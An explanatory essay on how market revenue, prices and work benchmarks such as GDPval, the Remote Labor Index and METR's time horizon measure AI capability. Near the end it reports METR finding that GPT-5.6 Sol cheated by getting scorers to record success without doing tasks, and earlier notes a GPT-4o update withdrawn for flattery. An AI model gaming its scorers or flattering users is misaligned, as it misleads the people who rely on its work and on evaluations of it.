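Several companies often sell the same open AI model, because its developer publishes the trained weights and anyone with enough chips can run them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares sellers on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models. Prices for the same open model varied widely, in a few cases with a standard deviation of 1.7 times the average. Faster sellers tended to charge more, and some sellers may run a slightly cut-down version. But they all start from the same weights, so the model's capability explains little or none of the difference in price.

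Different models also sell for different reasons, and it is much harder to tell how much of the difference is capability.

### Price cuts, subsidies and free access

How a price cut affects revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is 1.11. At that elasticity, a seller that cut a model's price by 10% would handle about 12% more tokens (the word fragments sellers use to meter usage), and its revenue would rise by about 1%. Much of that increase in tokens would come from customers switching from other sellers of the same model, so the elasticity for AI as a whole should be well below 1.11. If it is below 1, a general price cut lowers the industry's revenue even though people use the models more and the models are just as capable. The response may be larger over several years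 because firms need time to find new uses.

A subsidy can mislead in the other direction, by making revenue overstate what customers would pay at a price the company could sustain. Suppose a company sells a million subscriptions at $20 a month, and each costs $15 to serve. It cuts the price to $10 and sells 2.5 million. Monthly revenue rises from $20 million to $25 million with no change in the model, but a $5 million profit becomes a $12.5 million loss. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites evidence that AI companies earn a positive but modest margin on running their models, so such subsidies are probably not the norm. That margin doesn't include the cost of developing the next model, which investors largely pay for.

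Free access raises use but not revenue. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that programming made up most of the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, often over 80%, until late November 2025. Other uses then grew quickly, at about the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. Someone judging capability by token counts might have concluded that the model had become good at more things.

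Companies can also add AI to a product that people already buy. Brookings notes that some software companies do this without raising the price. If a word processor gains a good editing assistant and still costs $10 a month, its revenue doesn't reflect the assistant.

### Brand and default placement

Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Demirer and colleagues estimated this by relating the log of a model's price to its score on an index of eight tests, its age and a few other features. Being open lowers the log price by about 2, which multiplies the price by e^−2, or about 0.135. Yet open models handled only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% at their peak in August and a quarter again in December.

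Some buyers pay seven times as much for closed models with the same score. Demirer and colleagues suggest that these buyers may care about reputation, privacy or customer support, but also that the closed models may be better in ways the index doesn't measure. Only the first explanation is about something other than capability, and the price gap alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

A company could test how its brand affects demand by selling a model anonymously. OpenAI came close in 2025, when it offered GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha" before the official release. But Optimus Alpha was free, so comparing demand before and after the release would not separate the effect of the name from the effect of the price.

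Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, according to evidence in the American antitrust case against it, presumably because it expected the placement to bring searches that it wouldn't have won on quality alone. On the marketplace OpenRouter, software picks the seller by default if the developer doesn't, and it favours low prices, among other things. Some of the price sensitivity that Demirer and colleagues measured may therefore come from this software rather than from customers.

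Brand and placement mainly distort comparisons of which company has the better model. They distort the industry's total revenue less, because much of one seller's gain comes from other sellers. However, a preinstalled assistant can also bring in people who would never have looked for one.

### Switching costs

A firm that has built its software around one model must test and adjust that software before switching to another. In Microsoft Azure's data, which Demirer and colleagues also used, about half the firms that bought AI through the cloud used a single model in mid-2025. Most of the others still used one model for over 90% of their work, and were probably only experimenting with the rest.

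Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they started and tracked how long they stayed. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, as were about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later users of both models left sooner. Aubakirova and colleagues think each model was the first to solve some problem for its early users, who then built their systems around it.

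If so, capability attracted these customers and switching costs helped to keep them. The difference between early and late users can't come from the model alone, because both groups used the same one. But even in the loyal groups, about 60% of users were no longer active after five months, so switching costs can't have been very high for most of those users. Switching costs may be higher elsewhere. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and a developer using it can often change models by editing one line of code, while a bank may need months of security checks before switching.

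Switching costs delay the effect of capability on revenue. A company whose model has fallen behind keeps customers who would choose a rival if they were starting afresh, so the rival earns less than it otherwise would.

### Attachment to a model's manner

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

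The protests show that some customers would pay for the weaker model, but not how many would have cancelled their subscriptions. Users can also prefer a manner that is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, although users who tried it in tests had liked it.

Manner matters most when people use AI for company or entertainment. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay and storytelling made up over half of the use of open models on OpenRouter. Staying in character through a long story is arguably a capability too, but tests of mathematics or programming don't measure it. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate research should therefore not count revenue from roleplay as progress towards that.

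### Buying without a measured gain

Firms often pay for AI before they know what it will do for them. Korinek and McKelvey note that some customers use very powerful models for simple tasks, or use AI where it makes little difference. The seller earns the same revenue whether or not the work was worth doing.

A purchase may also fail to help because something else is holding up the work. Suppose an insurer buys an AI that drafts excellent claims letters in one minute, where an employee took thirty. Each claim still waits three weeks for a doctor's report, so the insurer settles no more claims than before. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, expect cases like this wherever AI speeds up steps that weren't limiting output or firms haven't yet reorganised their work around it.

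The insurer's spending overstates how much AI has helped it, but not how well the AI writes letters. The unchanged number of settlements doesn't show that the AI can't do the job. If the insurer cancels after a year, revenue will fall, but not because the model got worse.

### How companies book cloud sales

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the money. Anthropic books the customer's whole payment as revenue and treats the cloud company's part as a cost. OpenAI books only the share it receives. If a customer pays $100 and the developer's share is $70, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI would record $70.

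The effect on the totals depends on figures that the companies don't fully disclose. If a quarter of Anthropic's $68 billion a year came through clouds that kept 30%, OpenAI's method would reduce that revenue to about $63 billion. The difference would matter for deciding which company is larger, but not whether AI companies earn trillions.

How a developer books cloud sales affects its growth rate only if the share of sales made through clouds changes. Suppose customers spend $100 million on a developer's models in one year, $20 million of it through clouds, and $300 million in the next, $150 million of it through clouds. Revenue triples if the developer books all of that spending, but rises 2.7-fold, from $94 million to $255 million, if it books only a 70% share of the cloud sales.

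### The logit demand equation

Economists have dealt with similar problems in the markets for cars and breakfast cereal. A common starting point is the logit model. Every buyer gives each product a rating, made up of a part that all buyers share and a part that reflects personal taste, and picks the product with the highest rating. Buying nothing is also an option, and the shared part of its rating is set to zero. If personal tastes follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, a product's market share divided by the share of people who buy nothing equals e to the power of the shared rating. Taking logarithms gives

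ln(s_j) − ln(s₀) = q_j − αp_j + ξ_j.

Here s_j is the share of potential buyers who choose model j, s₀ is the share who buy nothing, q_j is the model's measured quality, p_j is its price, and α is the price coefficient, which measures how much each extra dollar deters buyers. The last term, ξ_j, covers all the unmeasured factors that affect buyers' choices.

In an invented market, model A has a 30% share at $5, model B has a 10% share at $3, and 60% of people buy neither. (These are not the A and B of the laptop example.) The price coefficient is 0.2. A's lead in log share is ln(0.30/0.10), or 1.10. But A costs $2 more, which should reduce its lead by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so correcting for price raises the lead to 1.50. At equal prices, A would outsell B by about 4.5 to 1. In money, the corrected lead is worth 1.50/0.2, or $7.50 per buyer.

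The 1.50 still includes brand and placement. If A comes preinstalled on most office computers and this accounts for 1.0 of its lead, only 0.5 is left for quality. If it accounts for 1.8, B is the better model. Market shares and prices would be the same in both cases. To tell which is true, an economist would have to compare offices that have A preinstalled with similar offices that don't, or measure quality in some other way and put it into the equation as q.

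### Estimating the price coefficient

The correction for price also depends on α, which has to be estimated from data. If α were 0.5 instead of 0.2, A's lead would be 2.10. Estimating α by checking whether cheaper models sell more makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, because better models usually cost more and also sell more.

Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing sellers of the same open model. Instead of using the logit equation, they relate the logarithm of the tokens a seller handles in a day to the logarithms of its price, its speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. Their data contain 32,539 observations, each for one seller, one model and one day.

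Comparing all models together gives a price elasticity of demand of only 0.55. Comparing only sellers of the same model raises it to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity raises it to 1.11. Ignoring differences between models would therefore have understated the response to price by about half.

The method can't measure a model's quality, because it works by removing quality from the comparison. Each model gets its own adjustment, which absorbs everything its sellers have in common, including the model's capability, its developer's reputation and the publicity it has had. The estimate also comes only from open models, because closed ones cost nearly the same wherever they are sold. Buyers of a famous closed model may care less about price.

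### What happens when a new model is released

A model release changes the available capability on a known date, so it might show how much capability adds to demand. Demirer and colleagues studied six releases on OpenRouter. For each, they tracked use of the new model and the five most popular models at the time for 20 days before and after. The method assumes that nothing else disturbed the market in those weeks. The paper replaces Fradkin's solo preliminary analysis, in which new models also gained users quickly and then levelled off within weeks.

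Two of the releases had nearly opposite effects. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most capable models of its time, on 24 February 2025. Use of the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, and OpenAI's and Google's models lost very little. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had released on 5 February, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. It took few users from other models, and total use grew as more people used it.

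Anthropic usually charges about the same for a new Sonnet as for the old one, so customers who moved from 3.5 to 3.7 got a better model for roughly the same price. In those weeks, a clear advance in capability brought in little new demand, while a cheap model that did not advance the frontier seems to have brought in a lot. Twenty days is a short time, though, and Claude 3.7 may have won customers later or kept some who would have left.

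The releases also expose a weakness in the simple logit equation. Suppose a third model enters the invented market and wins 20%. Under the equation, it takes a fifth of each existing share, so A falls from 30% to 24%, B from 10% to 8%, and the people who buy nothing from 60% to 48%. But if the new model is A's successor and behaves like Claude 3.7, it takes nearly all of its 20 points from A, which falls to about 10%. More complicated versions of the equation allow some products to be closer substitutes than others, but economists still have to decide or estimate which ones are.

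### Who is missing from 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova and colleagues studied over 100 trillion tokens, in one of the largest studies of its kind. They had records of billions of requests over about two years, including the model, price and length of each but not the text. An automatic classifier sorted about 0.25% of the requests by subject.

Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's price and its use. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash about $0.15, yet Claude was used roughly one and a half times as much. A small Qwen model at $0.05 was hardly used. The researchers conclude that demand is not very sensitive to price and that users will pay for quality.

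The second conclusion is plausible, but the first doesn't follow. The comparison is between models of very different quality, and the expensive ones are mostly better. If Anthropic had cut Claude's price by 10%, use might have risen by much more than 0.7%. Demirer and colleagues found a response more than ten times as large when they held the model fixed, although they were measuring competition between sellers of the same model, not between models.

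Employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z wrote the study. It recommends that developers use many models, and OpenRouter, which charges a fee on each request, benefits when they do. That is a reason to check the advice against other data, though not to doubt the counts.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that their OpenRouter data covered just under 1% of the market for running language models. The data exclude large firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, ChatGPT subscribers, and companies that run models on their own computers. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as mostly young companies that build apps, and programming made up nearly half of recent use.

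OpenRouter's data also leave out people who buy nothing, and the logit equation can't be used without their share. In the invented market, suppose that a year later A has 45%, B has 15% and 40% of people buy neither. A's log share relative to buying nothing has risen from −0.69 to 0.12, so A has become much more attractive. But A's share among buyers was 75% in both years. Data on buyers alone can therefore help to compare two models on the same day, but can't show whether all models have become more attractive since last year, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Even if the data included people who buy nothing, the rise would reflect both better models and diffusion.

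### How much capability buyers need

Demand also depends on how difficult the buyers' tasks are. Someone who already gets good translations has no reason to pay for a model that is better at physics. On the index that Demirer and colleagues use, the best model in December 2025 scored over 0.7, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers used models that averaged 0.51, and people who wanted translations used models that averaged 0.32.

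Price is an equally poor guide to difficulty. Customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.16 for legal questions, though few people would say that search optimisation takes about nine times as much intelligence as law.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, make this problem explicit. In their model of an AI company, the price of a token is

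p = ωf(q) − δt,

where t is the number of tokens sold, q is the model's quality, and ω and δ are constants. The function f turns quality into demand. Hao and Merrill assume that each customer needs some minimum quality before the model is useful, so the shape of f depends on how many customers have low requirements and how many have high ones. They call this the major challenge in setting up the model, and they have to assume a family of shapes.

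The choice of f greatly affects any estimate of quality from price. Suppose f rises from 1 to 2, which doubles the highest price that a token could fetch. Quality has then risen from 2 to 3 if f(q) = q − 1, but from about 2.7 to 7.4 if f(q) = ln q. Hao and Merrill calculate that the industry's present spending on training would be the most profitable choice if f had a shape close to the first. But this assumes that AI companies know what their customers will want and spend accordingly, so the result is better evidence of what the companies hope for than of what their customers want.

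### Quality-adjusted prices

Revenue can also grow slowly because AI of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a firm spends $100 on ten market reports at $10 each. A year later an equally good report costs $1, and the firm spends $200. The seller's revenue has doubled, but the firm gets 200 reports of the same quality, 20 times as many as before.

Statisticians have long made this kind of correction for computers. The American consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters from 2005 to 2018, as the blog Conversable Economist explains, but shoppers didn't pay three-quarters less. The index follows the price of a computer with the features of a 2005 model, which few people wanted by 2018.

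Something similar has happened with AI. According to Demirer and colleagues, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025, because they moved to better models as the old ones became cheaper. The model score for the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The average price per token therefore didn't reflect how much cheaper a given level of quality had become or how much the models in use had improved.

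### Where the 94% and the 2,600% come from

Korinek and McKelvey report a 94% yearly fall in the cost of AI and 2,600% yearly growth in its output. To calculate the fall in cost, they started with the OpenRouter prices that Demirer and colleagues collected, grouped models by benchmark score, and found the cheapest model in each group. They then combined the monthly price changes within the groups into one index. A new top group counts only from its second month, so the arrival of an expensive new model doesn't count as a price rise.

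This index fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier. But models' answers to the same questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. A dollar therefore bought only about 16 times as much useful output (35 divided by 2.2), and the cost of that output fell by 94% a year.

Korinek and McKelvey needed total spending to get from cost to output. They estimated the computing power of American AI data centres from their electricity use and valued it at the rental price of the chips. Spending grew 2.45-fold in 2024. Multiplying that by 16 gives 39-fold growth in the output of running AI models. They assumed that half of all computing power went into developing new models, where they estimated slower growth.

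| United States | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
| Output of running models, at fixed quality | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Output of developing models, at fixed quality | 782% | 788% |
| Total AI production, at fixed quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| "AI GDP", at fixed quality | 2,600% | 2,658% |

The 2,600% is the growth of a measure called AI GDP. If all data centres and AI laboratories stood on an island that imported electricity and labour and sold AI services to everyone else, AI GDP would be the value of the island's production minus its imports. It grows a little faster than production because the imports grow more slowly. Without the adjustment for quality, AI GDP grew by about 145% a year, to $251 billion in 2025.

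Growth of 2,600% a year in Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP overstates growth in the value of AI. In 2023 prices, their measure rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, more than the output of the whole American economy. The calculation values every token produced in 2025 at the 2023 price of a token of the same quality, but customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of those tokens at that price. Conversable Economist makes the related objection that the adjustment tracks what sellers produce, while extra speed and power may be worth less and less to buyers.

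Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, but argue that growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the gains. That holds for modest errors, but the result depends heavily on the price index. They note that official statisticians consider a 20% to 30% annual fall in quality-adjusted prices unusually fast. If the index had fallen 30%, the output of running models would have grown 3.5-fold in 2024 instead of 39-fold. The index also follows the cheapest model in each group, although many customers choose a more expensive one.

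### The adjustment needs a measure of quality

Bontadini and colleagues split the fall in AI's price, relative to other prices, into a sum:

π = inflation in other prices + growth in AI capability + fall in the listed price of AI.

Suppose that other prices rise by 3% a year, the listed price of a token stays the same, and a capability index grows by 60% a year. The relative price of AI then falls at a rate of 63% a year, and 60 of the 63 points come from the capability index. With an index that grew by 20%, the rate would be 23%. Statisticians can look up inflation and listed prices, but they have to supply the capability index themselves.

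Korinek and McKelvey's index is less demanding in one respect. It compares prices only among models with similar scores, so the step from 0.3 to 0.4 need not be as large as the step from 0.6 to 0.7. But it still requires models with similar scores to be about equally good. If a developer trains a small, cheap model on the test questions, its score could rise to that of a much better model, and the lowest price among models with similar scores could drop from $10 to $1. The index would then record a 90% fall in the cost of AI at fixed quality, although customers couldn't do anything they couldn't do the day before.

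Quality-adjusted output therefore can't be used to check whether benchmarks measure capability, because it is calculated using benchmark scores. An economist could instead define quality as everything other than price that leads buyers to choose a model, which is q and ξ together in the logit equation. That would need no benchmark, but a model would then count as better if it came preinstalled on a popular laptop.

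## Testing AI on paid tasks and real work

Several research groups test AI by giving it work that somebody would pay for and checking the result. This measures success at valued goals directly, whereas sales also depend on brand and placement. Neither can sway a judge who compares two reports without knowing who wrote them. Scores differ widely between tests, even for the same model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in one test and on 2.5% of the projects in another.

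### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval, the test with the higher scores, in September 2025. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. The 44 occupations range from compliance officers to film editors and together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client.

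Other experts from the same occupation see the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by an AI, and decide which is better or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI uses 220 of the tasks for these comparisons, and the usual score is the share that the AI wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at the benchmark's launch with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls its newest model state of the art on professional work, but OpenAI left GDPval out of the model's launch results.

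Because the score counts ties as well as wins, parity with professionals is above 50%. If two equally good lawyers tie in 20% of comparisons and each wins 40%, each scores 60% against the other. Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6% at launch, was therefore more than 2.4 points below parity. Ties also affect the gap between models. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while the ordinary GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%, so the gap is three points with ties and ten without.

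The score doesn't measure how much worse the losing work was, so an untidy slide and an invented figure that leads to legal action against the client each count as one loss. So 74% also doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of these jobs.

To work out what a given success rate is worth, Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets the AI try once, checks the result, and does the work herself if it isn't good enough. If the task takes her T hours, checking takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability w, she spends on average

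c + (1 − w) × T

hours. With seven hours of work, one hour of checking and a success rate of 50%, that comes to 4.5 hours, so she gets through her work about 1.6 times as fast. At a success rate of 10% it comes to 7.3 hours, and the AI wastes her time. She breaks even when w equals c/T, or one in seven here. All this assumes that an hour is enough to spot a bad result.

GDPval's tasks are also unusually self-contained. The instructions include everything the AI needs, there is nobody to consult, and no task depends on a company's own software or on knowledge that only long-serving staff have. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the results got worse. Judges may also have recognised some of the models, since Grok occasionally named itself in its work. Small changes in the set-up also affect the results. A general instruction to check the work carefully raised GPT-5's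 win rate by five percentage points.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole projects that people had already completed, mostly for paying clients. They paid freelancers on Upwork for past work and collected 240 projects in fields such as product design, architecture, video and audio. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29 hours, and the median price was $200.

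Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's on each project and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. This client is hypothetical, though the original client usually paid for the work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard.

The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 now leads the table in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* with 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The table has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. (An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which appears in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, rested on only 218 of the projects.)

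Some of that rise comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the current setup, which allows up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip. A separate AI critic reviews the work and sends it back for improvement. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. These changes make sense for measuring capability, but nobody has rerun the 2025 models under the new conditions, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

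The early rankings depended on very few projects. Manus, the leader in 2025, completed six. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, though freelancers had originally earned $1,280 for Claude's five and $858 for Grok's. For Fable 5, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points if we treat the projects as a random sample, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is fairly solid.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts, but the two rates are hard to compare because judges agree easily when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative once AI succeeds often enough to leave more room for disagreement.

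Replacing the human judges with an AI has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it gave earlier models about the right average score, then tried it on two newer ones. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the proper software and look at it, which current AI systems are bad at. The automated judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them.

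### Why the two scores differ so much

Both tests evaluated GPT-5.2, though at different effort settings, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between 71% and 2.5%. Much stricter judging on one test is also an unlikely explanation, because both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

Length doesn't seem to explain the gap in scores, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. In a third test, APEX-Agents, the tasks for bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers take only about two hours, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%. APEX-Agents' creators had revised the tasks to make them hard for AI, and they put the relevant files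 among many irrelevant ones.

The kind of output probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, delivered as text or office documents, and AI models learned from enormous amounts of text. The freelance projects mostly require visual or audio work, partly because the designers left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. In 2025 agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had wanted eight minutes, and drew houses that changed shape from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the agents' inability to check and correct such work. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents also had to use a less capable free program because the test computers couldn't run Photoshop.

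A test that combined the two sets of work in equal parts would have given GPT-5.2 about 37%, and different proportions would have given almost any score between 2.5% and 71%. The score depends on the choice of weights, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula. GDPval takes its weights from American wages and the Remote Labor Index takes them from a freelance marketplace, and both sources are easier to defend than an arbitrary reference machine. But neither test represents all paid work, because the designers removed physical work, teamwork and conversations with clients.

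Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs without eliminating them, because people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems right for jobs that depend on learning from corrections, like the assistant's job in Patel's biology lab example. None of the three tests includes a second task that depends on what the AI learned from the first.

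### METR's time horizon

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report the share of tasks an AI can do. METR instead reports how long a task can be before the AI fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. METR writes or selects the tasks, mostly in software engineering, and usually checks automatically whether a solution works.

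METR sets the length of each task by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. The current collection has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 20 minutes and 80 minutes combine to 40. This limits the effect of one very slow person, but leaving out the people who failed probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

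Each AI then attempts each task several times without help. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success on tasks that take people t minutes, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how much harder tasks get for the AI with each doubling in length. Suppose an AI makes 20 attempts at each of five task lengths.

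| Human time | log₂(t) | Successes out of 20 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 19 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 16 | 81% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 4 | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes | 10 | 1 | 5% |

The best fit has α = 4.30 and β = 0.717, so each doubling in task length roughly halves the odds of success. At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.30 / 0.717 = 6. The 50% horizon is therefore 2⁶ = 64 minutes. METR's actual fit also gives less weight to large families of similar tasks.

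A horizon of 64 minutes refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI may need only three minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against reading it as the time an AI can work unattended. An AI with this horizon can still fail at some tasks that take a person less than an hour. METR's scores come mainly from software tasks, and on the Remote Labor Index, AI success doesn't decline as the time a person needs increases. AI still can't reliably transcribe music, which takes a professional little time, but it can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

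#### The 80% horizon

An employer will rarely want an assistant who fails half the time, but the same curve also gives the task length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.30 − 1.386) / 0.717 ≈ 4.06. The 80% horizon is therefore about 17 minutes, roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a reason for such a large gap. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. If it completes 20-minute tasks 80% of the time, it completes hour-long tasks 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Its 80% horizon is then about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon about an hour. A user who wanted 99% reliability would have to keep to tasks of less than a minute. The rate of fatal mistakes is unlikely to be quite constant,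 because real AI systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which Kwa and colleagues give as one reason why horizons have grown.

#### Uneven steps and long tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Nguyen and Fithian show that some doublings are larger improvements than others, although comparisons of doubling times treat them all as equal. They estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 systems, without assuming in advance how difficulty changes with the time humans need. Difficulty rises steadily over most task lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply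 it by ten.

The horizon measures capability in units that anyone can understand, but the logarithm of those units isn't quite an interval scale. Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizon has grown exponentially. But some of the growth from about 4 minutes (GPT-4 in 2023) to over 30 minutes (the best models by early 2025) probably took less progress than the chart suggests.

Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes models above that limit when it fits a trend. In the worked example, the longest tasks take about 17 hours. Suppose a much better AI succeeds on 15 of 20 attempts at those tasks. If β stays the same and we use only those attempts, the curve crosses 50% at about 49 hours. With 18 successes, it crosses at about 143 hours.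 Three more successes nearly triple the estimated horizon, even though the AI has not been tested on any task longer than about 17 hours.

Cheating makes this weakness a serious problem. According to METR's report of June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if the attempts in which it cheated count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR said the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

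METR uses "cheating" to mean getting the scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended. For example, a program might find the hidden answers and print them. This would count as success under Legg and Hutter's definition, because it earns the reward, but not for a customer who ordered working software. Counting cheating as failure is right for someone who wants to know what the model will deliver. But it may understate capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. It is better to fix the scorer and run the test again.

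### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Because it measures people working with AI, it can count help with work that AI can't finish alone. The tasks come from a team's own projects. If AI cuts the time they take by 20%, the uplift is 1/0.8, or 1.25x.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84x.

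That result is no longer a good measure of AI, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and knew their code unusually well. It still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, since experienced developers judged their own work soon after doing it and got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR's later results, with newer tools, range from 1.04x to 1.2x, but these are probably too low because of selection. By then some developers were unwilling to do half of their tasks without AI, so they stayed out of the trial. Some who took part held back tasks for which they especially wanted AI. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. If AI does nothing for five of them and makes the other five four times as fast, the whole list takes 25 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.6x. But if she keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial,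 the researchers will find no uplift. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for a comparison.

At the other end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in a company survey. Their real uplift may well be higher than that of METR's developers, because they had newer models and work at a company that builds its own tools around them. But they estimated how long their work would have taken without AI, which nobody had measured. Someone who gets a chart from an AI in ten minutes may compare that with the two hours it would once have taken. If she would never have made the chart by hand, she has gained something of value but hasn't saved two hours.

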